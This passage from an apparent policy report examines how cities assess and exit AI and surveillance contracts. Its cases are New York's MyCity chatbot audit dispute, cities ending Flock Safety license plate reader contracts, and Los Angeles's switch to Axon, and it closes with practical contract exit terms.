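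Outsiders could not easily judge the city's arrangement with Microsoft. Their master agreement was not in the public record, according to *Rejecting Corporate Capture of New York City's Public AI Infrastructure Projects* (Brennan, 2024), the AI Now Institute's testimony to the city council. Brennan also said that Microsoft had withheld details of the training data as "proprietary to the vendor".

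### Two ways to calculate accuracy

The New York City Comptroller published an audit of the whole MyCity program on December 30, 2025. By then OTI, the city's technology office, had spent more than $100 million on MyCity through more than 120 agreements with about 50 vendors, and had requested about $81 million more.

The auditors and the agency disagreed about the chatbot even though they were using the same records:

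| Measure | OTI's figure | Auditors' figure | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Over 95% | 84.8% to 92.7% in August 2025 | OTI divided by the questions its report listed as "recorded", and the auditors by all questions asked |
| Negative ratings | About 2.25% | 71% | OTI divided by all responses, and the auditors by the 70 users who left a rating |

A chatbot's accuracy rate depends on the denominator. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, the system records 900 of them, and 864 get an accurate answer. The chatbot is accurate on 96 percent of recorded questions but only 86.4 percent of all questions.

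The auditors' method counts every unrecorded question as a failure, which is fair if the chatbot gave no useful answer but too harsh if the questions were spam. The audit does not explain why they went unrecorded, but it shows that failures to answer were common. OTI had analyzed 48 questions that the chatbot should have been able to answer, and the chatbot had not answered 23 of them, including one about who the mayor was. OTI's rate also left out answers it had classed as having "Room for Improvement".

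Users asked just over 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, or about 1,100 a month. Based on the auditors' figures, between 80 and 170 questions in August did not get an accurate answer.

The two figures for negative ratings probably describe the same people. Fifty of the 70 users who left a rating gave a thumbs down, which is 71 percent of ratings and about 2.3 percent of all questions. OTI's calculation assumes that everyone who left no rating was satisfied. The auditors' calculation avoids that assumption, but it could overstate dissatisfaction if annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating. Ratings on only 3 percent of questions could not settle the dispute. City staff could have settled it by grading a random sample of answers.

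OTI's monitoring also missed problems. Its August report listed no inconsistent answers, but when the auditors asked twice about a restaurant's trash, the chatbot first replied that it had no information and then gave a detailed answer. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the answer too. OTI objected that the auditors relied on isolated examples and that generative AI's answers naturally vary. The examples are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that the August report was wrong to list no inconsistencies.

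### Payment without proof of delivery

The audit's most serious finding about contracts concerns Innovative Business Concepts (IBC), a planning firm that OTI paid $2.5 million under four contracts. IBC was to supply items including a roadmap, detailed project plans and cost estimates, and OTI's project managers were to review and accept them. The auditors asked for these documents for months but received only general material, which they did not accept as proof that IBC had delivered the main items.

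OTI disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations. New York City Comptroller (2025) printed its 15-page rebuttal as an addendum to the audit. OTI said the auditors had judged MyCity by waterfall, an old method of managing software projects in which a team fixes the whole plan before building anything. OTI had used the agile method, in which teams build in short cycles and revise the plan as they learn. It had hired IBC only for July through September 2022, to set a general direction, and later vendors wrote the detailed plans. OTI also said the agreements let it drop or replace deliverables, that every contract had a city employee as project manager, and that IBC had met its obligations.

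The auditors replied that IBC's contract had allowed a mix of the two methods, partly to "retain the clarity and tracking system of the waterfall method". City rules also require a written change order when a contract changes. OTI had filed change orders to add work and money to two IBC contracts but none to remove a deliverable.

OTI's general argument about software is reasonable, but an agile project can still keep a record of what each vendor delivered and who accepted it. OTI had project managers, but its records could not show an outsider what the city had received for $2.5 million. OTI fairly objected that the auditors had concentrated on one early vendor out of about 50, which is too few to show how well the agency managed the rest. Parts of MyCity also worked, and OTI said that 81 percent of applications for child care benefits now came through the site.

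### Why the chatbot ended

In early 2026 Adams's successor, Mamdani, named the chatbot as one saving that would help close a $12 billion budget gap. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By February 4 the city had taken it down, leaving a notice on the page that the beta test had ended.

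The savings were tiny compared with the budget gap, as Mamdani acknowledged. It is unclear whether the half a million dollars was a yearly cost. The Markup noted that building the chatbot's foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. If the city was spending half a million dollars a year and usage in the summer of 2025 was typical, it was paying about $38 per question.

The city ended the chatbot after a member of Mamdani's transition team read the news reports and suggested cutting it to save money, according to a mayoral spokesperson. No contract term or test result prompted the decision. The chatbot stayed in service for 22 months after journalists showed that it gave illegal advice, and it might have lasted longer if Adams had still been mayor. If the city had set a pass mark of 95 percent across all questions, the chatbot would have failed on its August 2025 figures.

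### The decision to renew

Renewal is a city's best regular chance to drop a product, because the city can leave without giving a reason or paying a penalty. Many subscriptions renew automatically unless the customer gives notice 30, 60 or 90 days ahead, so the city must decide before the contract's last day. On October 8, 2026, New Bedford gave Flock Safety written notice that it would not renew a license plate reader contract expiring on November 12 (Bianchi, 2026, *New Bedford confirms it won't renew Flock license-plate reader contract*). Thirty-five days is enough to turn a system off but far too little to test it, run a competition and install a replacement. New York's police said that nearly six months was not enough to evaluate ShotSpotter before its renewal. A city that wants a real choice should start the review about a year before the contract ends.

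The review should cover errors and results as well as whether employees like the product. In Seattle, 500 city employees tried Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, and 185 users surveyed reported saving an average of two and a half hours a week. The city planned to offer Copilot to all staff from late February 2026, but a new mayor held off, according to OPB's *Seattle mayor pumps the brakes on the city's AI chatbot adoption* (2026). The survey was better evidence than most cities collect, but users estimated their own savings, and employees who disliked the tool may have been less likely to respond. A stronger review would also compare a sample of documents written with and without Copilot and count the mistakes in each.

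### Ways out of a contract

A city can leave a vendor in four ways:

| Way out | What the city needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Notice before the deadline | The contract renews automatically because nobody was watching the date |
| Termination for convenience | A clause that lets the city leave without giving a reason | A fee, or payment for the rest of the year |
| Termination for breach | Proof that the vendor broke a term, and usually a period for repairs | If the proof fails, the city may itself be in breach |
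| End of funding | A clause that cancels the contract if the council does not pay for another year | The city has to drop the service, and may not be free to buy a substitute |

Termination for convenience is the most useful of these for AI, because a city may lose confidence in a system without being able to prove a breach. Governments' templates often include it, but vendors' standard terms often leave it out. In some public contracts, if a termination for breach turns out to be unjustified, it counts as a termination for convenience, so the city pays for the work done but owes no damages.

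Termination for breach is worth the effort when the city wants money back or wants the vendor to pay for a replacement, but it depends on the contract manager's records. An agency in OTI's position would have struggled to claim that IBC had failed to deliver, because the agency's own files did not show what it had accepted.

Before asking the vendor to delete anything, the city should export its data in a common format, check that another program can open it, and set aside any records that public records law or a pending appeal requires it to keep. The deletion request should cover backups and copies held by the vendor's suppliers, and ask for a signed certificate for each. A department that tries the export once a year will find out early if the files are unusable.

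Transition help means the vendor keeps the service running for a fixed period, perhaps six months at the old price, and answers the next vendor's questions. The city has to negotiate this before it signs the contract.

Good exit terms save money even if the city never leaves its vendor. Suppose a rival offers an equally good chatbot for $90,000 a year, and switching would cost the housing department $60,000 in testing, moving records and retraining staff. Over a three-year renewal, the current vendor can charge up to $110,000 a year before switching becomes cheaper. If export and transition terms cut the switching cost to $24,000, the most the vendor can charge falls to $98,000 a year.

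Spreading the work among many vendors reduces this dependence. With about 50 vendors on New York's MyCity project, no single company could dictate terms to the city, but it was also harder to establish which of them was responsible for a fault. IBC had advised the city to buy an existing product, which it said would be quicker and cheaper. OTI told the auditors that relying on one vendor was risky but did not give them the analysis behind that view. OTI acknowledged that it would benefit from a larger technical staff of its own, and its budget plan for 2026 included 24 new employees to replace 16 consultant positions.

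### Cities that dropped Flock Safety

The largest recent group of AI contracts that cities have ended early or declined to renew is for Flock Safety's license plate readers. Secure Justice, an Oakland group that campaigns against surveillance, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped the company since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026 alone, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). The count is a good guide to the trend but overstates permanent departures. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions, relies on community reports, and dates each entry by the vote or announcement, not by when the cameras were turned off.

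The main complaint was about who could use the license plate data. Police elsewhere can search a city's plate images if the sharing settings allow it, so a city can formally own its data but have little control over who sees it. According to Police1's *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections* (2026), a university report in October 2025 described federal access to plate data without local agencies' consent. Many residents feared that immigration agents would use the cameras to find people.

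Audits of how police used the cameras produced mixed results. Pasadena Now's *Audit Finds No Misuse of Pasadena Police Flock License Plate Reader System* (2026) reports that an audit in Pasadena, California, found that searches in the Flock system served legitimate police purposes, with no sign of unauthorized access. This finding favors the system, but it concerns one department. Such an audit also depends on the reasons officers entered for their searches, so it could miss a false but plausible one.

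The Los Angeles audit covered results as well as access. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Los Angeles Police Department Automatic License Plate Reader System* (2026) examined August and September 2025. Alerts in those two months helped police recover 337 stolen vehicles and led to 68 stops and 74 arrests, according to *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026). Police also investigated 161 owners whose cars the system had wrongly identified as stolen, according to The Record's *LAPD sidelines relationship with license-plate reader company Flock Safety*. That is about one owner for every two cars recovered.

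The Record attributes the 161 errors to Flock, but the inspector general reviewed the department's whole system, which also used equipment from Axon and Motorola. An error log has to record the cause of each error, because the vendor is responsible if a camera misreads a plate, while the police are usually responsible if a plate stays on a list of stolen cars after the owner has the car back.

Most of the cities that left let their contracts run out. South Pasadena chose not to renew and began removing cameras in March 2026, according to a motion in the Los Angeles City Council (2026). The council in Albany, California, also rejected a replacement contract with Motorola for fewer cameras, days before its Flock contract ended in September (Aleksey, 2026, *Flock is out*). New Bedford's contract lapsed although the mayor had vetoed the council's temporary shutdown. Columbus, Ohio, will stop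 using plate readers when its contract expires on December 25, according to Focal News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026).

The vote reported in KOGO News' *City Council Votes To End Flock Camera Contract* (2026) took place in the San Diego City Council's budget committee, not in the full council.

Canceling was harder in Plymouth. In the summer of 2026, four police cars boxed in the journalist Joel Feder after Flock cameras wrongly flagged him. Three months later the city dropped the company, according to *My City Just Banned Flock After I Was Wrongfully Stopped* (Feder, 2026). A month after that, Flock still would not say when it would remove its equipment, so the police chief unplugged the cameras, according to *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (Feder, 2026). Feder is hardly neutral, having been stopped himself, but a contract can prevent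 this kind of delay. It can set a removal date, charge the vendor for each day after it, and let the city disconnect the equipment in the meantime. Unplugging a camera doesn't delete the images it has already sent, so the city still needs the vendor to do that.

### Los Angeles changes vendors

Los Angeles police had used Flock's cameras under a three-year agreement since July 2023. In March 2026 a member of the Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the department, asked how Flock stored and shared the data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD's relationship with Flock Safety under scrutiny from oversight body* (2026). The agreement expired on July 11, and the department lost access to all 138 cameras. Police said they disputed the agreement's language on how Flock collected and used the data and had asked the company to re-examine it, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *LAPD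 ending agreement with surveillance company Flock Safety* (2026). The department wanted enforceable terms on data ownership, security and access by outside agencies. Flock called the lapse a pause and said it hoped to restore the partnership, according to Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight*.

Rogelberg (2026) reported that within a week the department said it was renegotiating with Flock. The council office for Los Angeles City Council District 13 complained that the police were not ending the relationship. The lapse still made sense as a bargaining move. The police had put up with unclear terms for three years, and they were in a much stronger position to change them once Flock was no longer being paid.

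On July 14 the Police Commission adopted the inspector general's recommendations. Under them, the department could not install new plate readers or sign new contracts for them until the city had gathered public comments and reassessed its vendors and data sharing. If the program continued, the commission would have to approve every vendor agreement regardless of cost, including those for the free and low-cost tools that usually escape review. The department would also audit access to the data each year.

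Ten weeks later, on September 22, the commission approved two agreements with Axon. One was a ten-year, $235 million contract for more than 1,600 patrol-car cameras that read license plates, along with body cameras, Tasers, cloud storage and software that drafts police reports. The other was a free three-month pilot of plate readers on streetlights. Police officials said they had tightened their rules on keeping and sharing data, and that the Axon contract would be the template for contracts with all plate-reader vendors, according to *LA Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026).

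Better data terms may well justify changing vendors, but the larger contract creates a new dependence. It runs three years longer than the average state AI contract, and it combines so many products that a city unhappy with the plate readers would have to consider how leaving would affect its body cameras and stored video. Los Angeles could reduce this dependence by securing the right to cancel each product separately.

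The pilot did not need the council's approval, so council members voted 10 to 4 on October 6 to claim authority over it, according to *LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026). Two weeks later, a committee recommended vetoing the plan, which would put up 30 cameras, according to *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program* (2026). Councilman Hugo Soto-Martinez wanted to send the pilot back to the commission until the city had met three conditions: an independent audit of how Los Angeles police and outside agencies had used plate data, commission oversight of all outside sharing, and stricter limits on how many employees could use the system.

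Rainey (2026) reported in *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program* that the council voted 9 to 6 for the veto on October 27, one vote short of the ten needed. Supporters of the pilot argued that the police were short of officers and that the cameras did not use facial recognition or record a person's race or immigration status. But a list of plates, times and places can still reveal where someone lives and works, so these limits do not resolve the concern about outside access.

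Councilman John Lee, who supported the pilot, asked the commission to audit its results, including which organizations had direct or indirect access to the data. He also asked it to confirm that safeguards were in place before any expansion, according to *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA* (2026). Lee's audit would take place before the city commits to a permanent program, while Soto-Martinez wanted one before any cameras were installed. Auditing after installation is defensible for a free pilot of 30 cameras, provided that the cameras are switched off after three months unless the commission has seen the audit.
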